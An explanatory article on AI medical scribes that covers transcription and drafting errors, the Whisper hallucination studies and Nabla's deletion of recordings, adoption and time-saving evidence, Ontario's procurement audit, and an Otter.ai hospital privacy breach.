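# AI scribes in medicine: errors in clinical notes, consent to recording, and patients' access to the record

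## How an AI scribe turns a visit into a medical record

An AI scribe is software that captures the conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts a medical note from it. It is also called an ambient scribe or ambient voice technology, because the microphone runs in the background while people talk. The clinician checks the draft and signs it, and the signed note becomes part of the patient's medical record. Doctors have used dictation software for much longer, but it only turns a clinician's deliberate speech into text. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out that a scribe both transcribes a conversation and interprets it.

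Other clinicians rely partly on the record when they treat the patient, and insurers consult it when they decide what to pay, so a mistake in a note can do harm years after the visit. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025) argued in *Beyond human ears* that health systems were adopting scribes faster than anyone was validating them.

### One visit, step by step

In an invented visit, Mrs Hale, who is 61, sees Dr Lind about a dry cough that has lasted three weeks, and her daughter comes along. Two months ago Mrs Hale started ramipril, a blood pressure tablet that can cause a cough. She mentions that penicillin once gave her a rash, and she shakes her head when Dr Lind asks about fever. The daughter adds that she herself has had asthma since childhood. Dr Lind listens to Mrs Hale's chest and says aloud that it is clear, but does not look at her throat. Dr Lind stops the ramipril, prescribes losartan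 50 mg once a day instead, and tells Mrs Hale to come back at once if she coughs up blood. They also talk about the car park.

Before recording begins, Dr Lind tells Mrs Hale about the scribe and, where the law requires it, obtains her consent. A phone or desk microphone then picks up only sound, so the head shake over fever is lost, as would be any examination that Dr Lind carried out in silence. A badly placed microphone can miss words, and in a shared room it can pick up somebody else's conversation.

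Speech recognition software turns the audio into a word-for-word transcript. Researchers usually score this step by word error rate, which counts the words swapped, dropped or inserted, relative to a correct transcript. A transcript with a low rate can still contain a serious mistake, because "fifteen" for "fifty" counts as one wrong word, just as "a" for "the" does. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), describes a test in which one system changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into at least ten minutes. Systems also often miss or misrecognise the small noises, such as "mm-hm", that patients use for yes and no. Errors are more frequent for non-native English speakers, and studies have found higher rates for Black patients than for white ones. Topaz and colleagues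 recount a case in which older dictation software changed "normal vascular flow" to "no vascular flow", which led to an unnecessary procedure.

The software also has to work out who said what, a step engineers call diarisation. When three people are in the room, it can attribute the daughter's sentence about asthma to Mrs Hale, and every later step will then treat Mrs Hale as having asthma.

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, then writes the draft note. It uses the transcript, and in some products earlier entries in the patient's record, and sorts the content under headings such as history, allergies, examination and plan. In one comparison that O'Kane and colleagues cite, the draft was ready about a minute after a 15-minute visit. Even with a perfect transcript, the model can leave out the warning about blood or describe an examination that never took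 place.

Dr Lind now has to check the draft against her memory of the visit. In simulated tests, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Omissions are harder for her to catch than wrong statements because she has to remember what should be there. Clinicians may also check a well-written draft less carefully than a rough one, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

The clinician's signature makes the text the official account of the visit, and she is responsible for it. Finally, the note is stored in the electronic record. Some products enter it directly, while others leave the clinician to copy and paste it, which adds a risk that Mrs Hale's note ends up in another patient's file.

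### Four classes of error

Audits of AI notes need categories to count with, and four cover most of what goes wrong.

- An *omission* is something relevant that somebody said in the visit and that is missing from the note. Mrs Hale's draft has no mention of coming back if she coughs up blood.
- An *addition* is content that nothing in the visit supports, which researchers also call a hallucination or fabrication. The draft contains the line "throat: no redness", although Dr Lind never looked.
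- A *wrong output* is a detail that does come from the visit but that the note gets wrong. Losartan 50 mg becomes losartan 15 mg.
- *Misplaced text* is a correct statement in the wrong part of the note. The penicillin rash appears in the story of the cough, and the allergy field stays empty.

The misplaced rash shows that an error's class is a poor guide to its danger. The note records the rash accurately but outside the allergy field, so a colleague who checks only that field before prescribing an antibiotic will miss it.

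Other researchers classify these errors differently. O'Kane and colleagues divide errors in the drafting step into hallucinations and omissions, while Topaz and colleagues put misattributed speech in its own category. Under the four classes above, the daughter's asthma in Mrs Hale's history counts as a wrong output.

### Why the draft contains things nobody said

Developers train a language model on a very large amount of text to estimate which word is likely to come next, and the model writes by repeating that step. Notes about coughs often have a line on the chest followed by a line on the throat, so once the draft contains "chest clear", some version of "throat normal" is a likely continuation even if nobody examined the throat. A template with a blank heading for the throat probably makes this even more likely.

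The transcript is part of the text that the model works from, which usually keeps the draft close to what people said. But the same calculation can also produce a sentence that fits the pattern of a note without restating anything from the conversation, and it reads just as well. Some vendors try to help clinicians tell the difference. Topaz and colleagues mention Amazon's HealthScribe, which links parts of the note to the transcript so that a clinician can look for the source of a line. These links help with additions but less with omissions, because a missing line has no link.

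Omissions are harder to judge, because a good note leaves out most of what people said. A transcript has, in principle, one correct version that anyone with the audio can check word by word, but doctors can disagree about what belongs in a note. The talk about the car park should obviously be left out. The head shake should be recorded as "no fever", though Dr Lind has to remember to add it. The daughter's asthma is arguable, since one doctor would put it under family history and another would leave it out.

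Notes written by people are also selective, sometimes for good reason. Topaz and colleagues cite a study of home-care nurses in which about half of the patient problems discussed never reached the record, in some cases because the nurses did not think them severe enough. O'Kane and colleagues report that AI scribes also differ from one another, with only 35.8% of statements consistent when different products processed the same encounter. Recording everything would not help, because a long note buries the two or three facts that the next doctor needs. A reviewer who marks an omission has therefore judged that the missing item belonged in the note, which is one reason published error rates are hard to compare.

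### What exists after the visit

Mrs Hale's nine minutes with Dr Lind can leave four separate objects behind. Arrangements differ between products, but the usual pattern is this:

| Object | What it contains | Who usually holds it | Who reads it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | The sound of the visit | The vendor (the company that supplies the scribe), on its servers, until deletion | Usually nobody |
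| Transcript | The words, with speaker labels | The vendor, often with access for the clinician | The clinician, when checking the draft |
| Draft note | The model's version of the visit | The vendor's system or the electronic record, until review | The clinician who reviews it |
| Signed note | The version the clinician approved | The clinic or hospital, in the electronic record | Other clinicians, insurers and the patient |

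Other clinicians and insurers therefore normally see only the signed note, and cannot tell from it what the model wrote and what Dr Lind changed. The note's wording can affect the bill, since many hospitals now use AI to suggest billing codes from the chart. Many scribes also draft referrals and patient letters from the same conversation, so a wrong dose may appear in several documents.

In the United States the vendor is probably a "business associate" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law (Gerke and Simon, 2025, *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*). A business associate is a contractor that handles patient information on the hospital's behalf and must follow the same law. Early scribes sent the recording, transcript and note to an outside company for human review, a step that newer versions skip.

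Products keep the audio for different lengths of time, and guidance from England's National Health Service (NHS) recommends automatic deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects privacy, but Gerke and Simon note that if nobody has validated the transcript before the recording is deleted, a physician who suspects an error can check it only against memory. If the transcript in Mrs Hale's case had "fifteen" in it, the best surviving evidence of what Dr Lind prescribed would then be wrong.

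### How many clinicians use scribes

Most US hospitals now have the software. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimated that 73% of hospitals used AI to document clinical encounters, based on a 2025 national survey of 2,203 hospitals. This was the most common use of AI among those the survey listed. The figure includes hospitals where only a few doctors use the scribe.

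Among individual physicians, the share is closer to three in ten. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, 28% used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, a category that includes more than scribes. That was up from 21% in 2024. Doximity, an online network for doctors, asked more specifically about voice-based tools such as scribes and found that 29% used them in January 2026, up from 20% the previous April. Access does not guarantee use. Vanderbilt University gave a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on one day in January 2025, and by the end of March they were using it for 20.1% of visit notes, according to *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026).

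The nearest figure for England covers the whole United Kingdom. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 general practitioners, in which 14% used a scribe and another 39% planned to start soon. The respondents came from an online doctors' network, and the 14% figure is probably out of date. *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care* (Robinson, 2026) reports that NHS England Midlands chose Heidi as its sole supplier in July 2026. Of the scribe users in the 2025 survey, 86% already used Heidi.

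None of these surveys covers Canada or Australia. Ontario has approved twenty products, but that number doesn't show how widely clinicians use them. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) measured uptake in one Melbourne department over a few weeks, which is too small a sample to estimate use across Australia.

### What the tools are for, and whether they deliver

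Health systems buy scribes mainly to relieve clinicians of paperwork. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the rollout at Cleveland Clinic, attributes the rapid uptake largely to demand from clinicians. Cost also matters, and Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) examined whether more billable work or fewer denied insurance claims might offset it in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*.

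AI scribes save clinicians a small amount of time. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five US academic centres. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time, a drop of about 10%, and completed about half a visit more per week. Their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved more, about 27 minutes. At four of the five sites clinicians chose whether to adopt, so some of the difference may reflect who volunteered.

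In a randomised trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 physicians to one of two products or to their usual routine for two months. One product, Nabla, cut time spent in notes by 9.5% relative to usual care. The other, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, made no significant difference. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which would dilute any effect. Simulations show much larger reductions. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation fell from 36.3% of the encounter to 11.2%. O'Kane and colleagues found that studies with financial ties to the product reported time savings more consistently than studies without them, which is a reason for caution about the wider literature.

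The apparent benefit for burnout is larger, but the evidence is weaker. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, pooled three studies and found that the odds of burnout roughly halved with a scribe. They rated the certainty as low because the participants were voluntary early adopters, and their estimate of the effect at a new hospital ranged from a large benefit to a large harm. The trial by Lukac and colleagues also found improvements in burnout-related scores, but these were secondary results that still need confirmation.

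Sixteen minutes a day seems too little to explain a change of that size. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-centre study, made the same point in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. Perhaps editing a draft is less tiring than writing a note from scratch, and Gong and colleagues found, with moderate certainty, that scribes reduced mental workload. However, none of the studies in their review used a validated instrument to measure how much effort clinicians put into checking the drafts.

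## Whisper: speech recognition that invents sentences

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022, is usually very accurate, but it sometimes writes whole sentences that nobody spoke. When a medical scribe uses Whisper, these false sentences can pass from the transcript into the medical record. Anyone can download Whisper for free and build it into a product, as Nabla, one of the larger scribe vendors, did.

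### The study of 13,140 clips

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper invents text. They used recordings from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and a comparison group who do not. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The interviewees described pictures, retold fairy tales and talked about their lives. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of speech from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, averaging ten seconds. The archive already had human transcripts to compare with Whisper's.

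The researchers ran the same audio through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023, because invented text usually changed between runs while real speech came out much the same. A program picked out segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and Whisper had written more than the person had said. The researchers then checked these segments by hand. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first run added an instruction to combine softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added one about dipping sticks in egg wash.

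They confirmed inventions in 187 segments, or 1.4% of the total, which the paper's abstract rounds to 1%. The true share was probably higher, because this method misses any invention that Whisper produced the same way twice. The rate is for ten seconds of speech. If every ten seconds of Mrs Hale's nine-minute visit carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one invented passage would be about 50%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that a visit resembles these interviews and that the software is still the early 2023 version.

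The 187 segments produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and the researchers classed 38% of those as harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, and false names, relationships or health conditions in 13%. The researchers also found what they called false authority, such as a website address or thanks to viewers, in 8%. The 38% figure doesn't apply directly to medicine, because a doctor would delete "Thanks for watching" at once, while an invented illness or drug could pass for something the patient said. When one interviewee mentioned a viral illness, Whisper added that the speaker had taken a nonexistent drug, "hyperactivated antibiotics".

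Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the comparison group. The gap remained when the researchers matched the two groups on age, gender, education and other characteristics. They suspected that pauses caused it, because 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no speech, against 15% for the comparison group. But the share of audio without speech was only slightly higher in segments with invented text (29%) than in the rest (26%), so pauses are probably only part of the explanation.

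### How silence becomes a sentence

Whisper first converts the audio into numbers that represent the sound. A second part of the model, the decoder, then predicts one word after another, as the drafting model does, but with the sound to guide it. When somebody speaks clearly, the sound largely determines the next word. If nobody speaks for ten seconds while Dr Lind listens to Mrs Hale's chest, the microphone picks up only some rustling, so the decoder chooses each word based almost entirely on which words usually follow the previous ones.

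The correct output at that point is nothing, so the decoder has to end the text. Zolkepli (2026) argues in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that Whisper is worst at this because its training taught it to write fluent text. Once the decoder has written one false word, that word helps to determine the next, and a complete sentence can follow. OpenAI hypothesizes something similar in Whisper's model card, its public documentation on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Many of the invented sentences resemble captions from online videos, probably because Whisper's training data included many such captions.

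Misheard words still sound like the right ones, so a reader can guess what the speaker said. Koenecke and colleagues give the example of "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins". An invented sentence corresponds to nothing in the audio, so a reader can't use it to recover the speaker's words. Word error rate does not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

### Nabla and the deleted recordings

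In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using Nabla's scribe, which was built on Whisper and had transcribed an estimated 7 million visits (Burke and Schellmann, 2024, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*). OpenAI's documentation advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains", and the company told the reporters that it was continually working to reduce hallucinations.

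The article and the academic study are not fully independent, because Schellmann worked on both and the Pulitzer Center supported both. The reporters also spoke to developers who had seen far higher rates, including one who found invented text in nearly all of his 26,000 transcripts. Those accounts are hard to compare with the 1.4%, since a long recording gives Whisper many more chances to make an error than a ten-second clip. The article describes no case in which an invented sentence reached a patient's record through Nabla. Outsiders would have struggled to find one, because visits are confidential and Nabla erased the audio.

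Nabla (2024) replied two days later in *How Nabla uses Whisper* that it had trained its own model, starting from Whisper, on 7,000 hours of medical conversations. According to the post, a language model split each draft note into separate facts and kept only those for which it found proof in the transcript and the patient's other information. The clinician then reviewed the note soon after the visit.

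In a second post, *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine*, Nabla (2024) reported that its model had produced no hallucinations on the 187 segments from the study. This is limited evidence of reliability because the researchers had selected those segments for Whisper's failures in early 2023, and another model could fail on different ones. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the same segments in December 2023, even Whisper invented text in only 12. They credited recent updates for most of the improvement.

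Nabla's chief technology officer told the Associated Press that the company erased recordings for "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected: "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Nabla's automatic check relies on the transcript, so it does not solve this problem. It can catch a claim that the drafting model added, but if the speech recogniser has wrongly written that Mrs Hale took antibiotics, the check will treat that sentence as evidence for the same claim in the note.

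Without the audio, nobody can listen again or run the recording through Whisper a second time, which is how the researchers found the invented sentences. Nabla also said that users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue in 9 million visits, but users could not have reported hallucinations they didn't notice.

The company defended deleting the audio by arguing that storing every visit by default would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved. A stored recording can also become the subject of a legal dispute, as in *Raphael v. Mantei*, discussed later. Clinicians could keep the audio of a particular visit if their employer allowed it and the patient consented. Even a modest sample of these recordings would let a hospital measure how often the transcripts were wrong.

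There is little public evidence on how Nabla's transcripts have performed since. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* (2026) says that physicians in the randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies in notes, but such reports do not show whether the errors began in the transcript or the draft. Nabla's documentation from November 2025, as summarised in MedOne Systems' *IRM Requirements* (2026), gives an average accuracy of 95%, which means about one word in twenty is wrong if the figure counts words, and warns of trouble with complex medical terms in difficult audio.

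### What newer tests have found

Whisper still invents text when nobody is speaking. When Zolkepli tested version large-v3 on 42 clips of quiet room noise, it produced words for 61.9% of them. Other tests of the same version on audio without speech found different rates. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 40.3%. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9%, which fell to 27.3% after a correction. The results depend on the sounds, the settings and whether a lone full stop counts as text. None of these figures measures the error rate in medical visits, which consist mostly of speech.

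Changing a speech recogniser so that it invents less text can also make it delete real speech. In Zolkepli's tests, one modified version of Whisper wrote words on 16.7% of the quiet clips, but it recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. In a medical visit, the lost phrase could be a patient's one-word answer. Zolkepli then trained Whisper both on audio without speech and on recordings in which a voice says the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best version wrote words on 2.4% of the quiet clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases.

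Koenecke and colleagues found no invented text when they ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. This is no longer true. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four speech recognisers from other developers produced text for 25% to 36% of files that contained only noise.

Tests with medical language suggest that mishearing is now a more common danger than invented text. In *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records*, O’Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2025) read 200 dental records aloud to ten systems. An older version of Whisper invented text in 57 transcripts, one scribe did so once, and the other eight systems never did. But every system made errors that could affect care. Some mishearings were easy to spot, such as "broccoli"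 for "buccally", which means towards the cheek.

In October 2026, the same team reported a similar test in *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026). They read 100 surgical case reports aloud to eight systems and counted errors that changed the clinical meaning without being obvious. Depending on the system, between 30% and 68% of transcripts had at least one such error. The figure was 44% for Whisper, 54% for the scribe Heidi and 62% for the scribe Tortus, so a recogniser's tendency to invent text is a poor guide to how often it misrecognises words.

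The best result came from an experimental system in which the language model GPT-5 corrected another recogniser's transcript. It fixed 51 of 89 clinically significant errors, including a garbled name of the antibiotic flucloxacillin. It could not reliably correct numbers, because "6%" is as plausible as "60%" in many sentences. It also introduced four new errors, one of which changed "malformation" to "malignant".

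Both tests used a person reading aloud, which is easier to transcribe than a conversation. In *MedWER* (2026), MedASR, a recogniser built for medical dictation, handled medical terms better than any general-purpose system on recordings of accented English full of drug names. But its overall word error rate was 42.8% on doctors' speech from 57 consultations.

### Whose speech the software gets wrong

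People with severe speech impairments face some of the highest error rates. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the team behind the Whisper study, compared six services on AphasiaBank interviews. Every service had a word error rate 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia. The average ranged from 11.7% for anomic aphasia, a mild form that mainly affects finding words, to 30.5% for global aphasia, the most severe. The transcripts date from October 2023, so current products may do better.

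Only Whisper invented text in that comparison. The researchers confirmed 56 cases, and 53 of them involved speakers with aphasia, who had supplied about 70% of the recordings. Whisper ranked third in accuracy for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia, so a hospital could not use one average score to choose the best product for all its patients.

The racial gap can be even larger. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* describes a study of home-care visits in which one Amazon system had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. The study tested four systems, including Whisper, and all did worse for Black patients. A 2026 commentary on nursing scribes, *Beyond Time Saved*, attributes the gap to training data with too few examples of some dialects.

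The effect of a speaker's accent depends on the recording. In the dental test, the narrator's accent made no difference in clean audio and only a small one with background noise. Accent matters more in conversations. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) tested role-played phone calls in fourteen English accents and found large gaps between accents, even for systems with good average scores. Some systems in *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) had error rates of 12% to 18% for Kenyan and Ugandan English, but rates for West and North African accents were two or three times as high. Performance fell further in conversations, including medical ones.

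Whisper is close to useless for some languages. Zolkepli measured its errors per character in 58 languages and found a rate of about 1% for Spanish, Italian and Dutch, but above 140% for Amharic, Khmer and Somali. The rate can exceed 100% because added characters also count as errors.

Researchers know less about how these gaps affect finished notes. A separate paper on evaluating scribes, also called *Beyond Time Saved*, points out that most published evaluations involved English-speaking patients in straightforward visits. One nursing study suggests that poor transcripts lead to more false notes. In *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, a language model added unsupported content to 20% of its outputs when given an unadapted recogniser's transcripts, and to 8.6% when given human ones. After the researchers trained the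 recogniser further, the 20% rate fell to about 8%.

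## Ontario: twenty approved products and two test conversations

Ontario's government tested AI scribes before recommending them to doctors, and all 20 products it approved made at least one mistake in the test. The results became public in May 2026, when *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had chosen the products. The report came from Ontario's Auditor General, Shelley Spence, an independent official who checks how the government runs its programs. Her staff reviewed the vendors' bids and the written comments of the province's evaluators, but did not test any scribes themselves.

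### How the province chose the products

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, ran the competition in consultation with the Ministry of Health, Ontario Health and OntarioMD, a subsidiary of the provincial medical association. The winners joined a list from which clinicians could buy at a discount under a standard contract, though clinicians were free to buy products that were not on the list. OntarioMD told clinicians in its *June 2025 eTips Newsletter* (2025) that the listed vendors were "pre-vetted".

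In the first stage, vendors declared that their products met requirements such as having security controls and generating comprehensive notes. Vendors that made this declaration moved to a second stage, which Supply Ontario scored out of 530 points.

The accuracy test was part of the second stage. Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated conversations between a clinician and a patient. The bidders ran the recordings through their software offline and returned the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether each note was accurate and complete.

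Nobody from the province watched the software work, so a vendor could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best note, or corrected a note by hand. The Auditor General raised this as a risk but did not report that any vendor had done it. She recommended live demonstrations in future. A later national program that drew on Ontario's work included live demonstrations, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026).

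The tests are considerably older than the audit. OntarioMD's *Sustainable implementation of AI*, a set of slides from January 2025, describes the procurement as under way and gives March as the target for publishing the list. The list took effect on 27 April 2025, according to Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*. Heidi, a vendor that did not make the list, wrote in an open letter that the process had started six months earlier (Heidi Health's *Dear Canadian clinicians*). The vendors therefore probably produced their notes between late 2024 and April 2025. The C.D. Howe Institute's summary of a talk by Spence says the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025, but the test must have come before the April list.

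### What the notes got wrong

Twelve of the 20 products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine made up information, such as therapy referrals and blood test orders that nobody in the recordings had mentioned, and a statement that the patient had anxiety.

Another invented line was "no masses found". A mass is a lump, which can be a sign of cancer. A doctor who reads that line later will assume that a colleague checked for one, and may put off an examination or a scan. This is the same kind of error as "throat: no redness" in Mrs Hale's draft, but the consequences could be more serious. An invented normal finding is also harder to catch than a wrong drug, which a pharmacist or the patient may notice, because it gives nobody a reason to look again.

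Omissions were the most common problem. Seventeen products left out key details about the patient's mental health, 11 of them in one of the two tests and six in both, so 23 of the 40 notes had this kind of gap. The audit's chart of inaccuracies counts only the six products that left out details in both tests, or 30%, and the C.D. Howe Institute repeats that figure. The chart alone therefore makes omissions look like the rarest of the three problems.

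The evaluators judged finished notes, so their results do not show which step went wrong. The speech recogniser may have mistranscribed the drug's name, or the drafting model may have changed it. The audit does not name the drugs.

### What two recordings can show about error rates

The audit's percentages are shares of products, so the finding that 60% recorded a wrong drug does not mean that a doctor should expect a wrong drug in 60% of notes. The products also all processed the same two conversations, so their mistakes are not independent. One drug name that was unusually hard to recognise could account for all 12 failures, and with a different pair of recordings, two products or all 20 might have failed.

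Two conversations give very little information about how often any one product makes mistakes. A scribe that makes a serious error in one visit out of ten has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of making none in two visits. One that makes a serious error in half of all visits still has a 25% chance. If a product fails one test out of two, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true error rate runs from about 1% to 99%. That interval assumes the two conversations were a random sample of real visits, which they were not. The province would have needed about 140 visits per product to measure an error rate of around 10% to within five percentage points.

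Two recordings can still show that a type of error happens, and one instance, such as an invented examination, is enough. The test probably also made the products look better than they are, because the vendors knew the province would grade these notes and could prepare them without supervision. Most products failed even under those conditions, so their errors are unlikely to be rare. The audit doesn't show whether doctors would have done better, since it reports no comparison with notes that people wrote from the same recordings.

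### How a product could pass with zero for accuracy

The accuracy of the notes counted for 20 of the 530 points. The table combines some of the sub-scores that the Auditor General of Ontario lists separately.

| Criterion | Maximum score | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 89 |
| Security controls | 93 | 55 |
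| Willingness to accept the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 43 |
| Business, such as training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| **Total** | **530** | **405** |

A vendor needed 371 points to pass, and no criterion had a minimum score. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy could still earn up to 510 points, and one that also scored zero for security and bias controls could earn up to 407. The average approved vendor earned 12 points for accuracy and would still have passed without them, with 393.

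Presence in Ontario mattered far more. A vendor with no points for it could score at most 530 − 159 = 371, so it needed full marks on everything else to pass. OntarioMD's newsletter told doctors that vendor location "was not a requirement". This was accurate, because the province did not disqualify vendors for being foreign, but it was misleading. Heidi, an Australian company, was still choosing the location of its first Canadian office when it learned that it had failed. Its letter does not give its scores, so it is unclear whether it failed because of its location.

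The province also relied heavily on vendors' claims about security. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors submitted no outside security audit or certification, and five submitted no assessments of security threats and privacy risks. All declared that they had the necessary documents. Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe how they guarded against bias, such as misunderstanding patients with certain accents, but did not ask for test results. The Investigative Journalism Foundation later found that one approved vendor had used testimonials from doctors who did not exist, according to Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*.

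The Auditor General recommended giving accuracy, security and bias more weight in future. Supply Ontario refused, arguing that the mandatory and scored requirements together already gave them enough. This argument is weak for accuracy, because vendors themselves attested that they met the mandatory requirements. But the agency agreed to set minimum scores in future competitions, which would fix the worst of the problem if accuracy gets its own minimum. In its reply, it promised thresholds that emphasise security and privacy and did not mention accuracy.

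### The government's defence

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors arose while the province was testing products, not in actual use, and that doctors make the final decisions about prescriptions (CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026)). The test involved no real patients, but the province then approved the products that had made the errors, and the audit mentions no second test before clinicians could buy them through the program. Spence told reporters that her own doctor had recently used a scribe during her appointment and that she had asked for the notes to be checked.

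A spokesperson for Health Minister Sylvia Jones said there were no known reports of patient harm and confirmed that about 5,000 physicians were involved, according to the news site The Slop. The absence of reports is only mildly reassuring, because once a doctor has signed a note that names the wrong drug, the error looks like the doctor's own, and a patient could be harmed without anyone connecting it to the scribe.

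Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, objected that the audit described products from 2024 and did not cover current use. He told Canadian Healthcare Technology (*Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes*, 2026) that the industry had known for years that scribes hallucinate, and that every serious deployment assumes clinicians review the notes. He also said that 28% of Canadian physicians now use scribes.

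Falk is right that the results don't show how well a product works today. The criticism of the procurement still holds, because the province approved the products on the evidence it had at the time. The approved vendors also did not have to compete again when the province reopened the list in January 2026, because only new vendors could apply (Supply Ontario, 2026). All 18 vendors on a December 2025 copy of Supply Ontario's list were still listed in July 2026, along with 11 new ones, including Heidi.

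### The proposal for a mandatory attestation

Crawford and Falk both rely on the doctor to catch the scribe's mistakes. OntarioMD's guidelines told doctors to review each note, but the approved products did not have to make them confirm that they had. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that Supply Ontario require vendors to add an attestation step, in which the clinician confirms having reviewed the note. She also urged the province to learn from other jurisdictions such as England, whose health service tells hospitals to use only scribes registered as medical devices.

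Supply Ontario accepted the recommendation but committed only to working with vendors to determine whether mandatory confirmation was feasible in future procurements. The current arrangement runs until April 2028. The requirements on Supply Ontario's website in July 2026 included the ability for clinicians to edit notes, but not attestation. In June, Spence said the government had reported acting on some of her recommendations. The only change to existing scribe contracts in Supply Ontario's published reply is that vendors must now provide a security report every year. Spence's office will check progress after two years and again after five.

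An attestation would at least record that a particular clinician claimed to have checked a particular note. That would be useful in Ontario because, under the province's criteria, scribes should destroy their copy of a note once the clinician has reviewed it and uploaded it to the patient's record. After that, nobody can compare the draft with the signed version to see whether the clinician changed anything.

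But a clinician can tick a box without reading the note, and someone who sees 30 patients a day may soon do it out of habit. A log of how long the draft was open and what the clinician changed would be better evidence of review, though it wouldn't prove that the final note was right. Doctors told the journalist Glauser that scribes are accurate when a physician reviews their notes. The Ontario test can't confirm this, because the evaluators saw only unreviewed drafts. A pilot in California later measured how often clinicians catch the errors.

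### The hospital meeting that recorded itself

Approving a list of scribes doesn't stop people from using unapproved tools already on their phones. On 23 September 2024, before the list existed, the transcription tool Otter.ai joined an online meeting at an Ontario hospital and recorded doctors discussing seven patients with liver conditions. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) describes the incident.

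A physician who left the hospital in June 2023 had used his personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy, and nobody removed him from the invitation after he left. The meeting was therefore still in his personal calendar when he installed Otter.ai on his own device in September 2024. Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* explains that Otter.ai can read a user's calendar, join the meetings in it and send out a summary without anyone pressing a button. The tool recorded the meeting without notice, and the doctors found out only when it emailed them a summary and a link to the transcript.

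The information included the patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. Of the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital reported the breach on 17 December 2024, nearly three months after the meeting. Two of the seven patients had died, and the hospital wrote to the other five that same day.

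The hospital then blocked Otter.ai and similar tools on its network. That probably would not have prevented this breach, since the former physician no longer worked there and had installed the tool on a personal device. The commissioner's office recommended a more direct safeguard, a virtual lobby where the host must manually admit each participant. It also told the hospital to check that departing staff lose access to calendar invitations.

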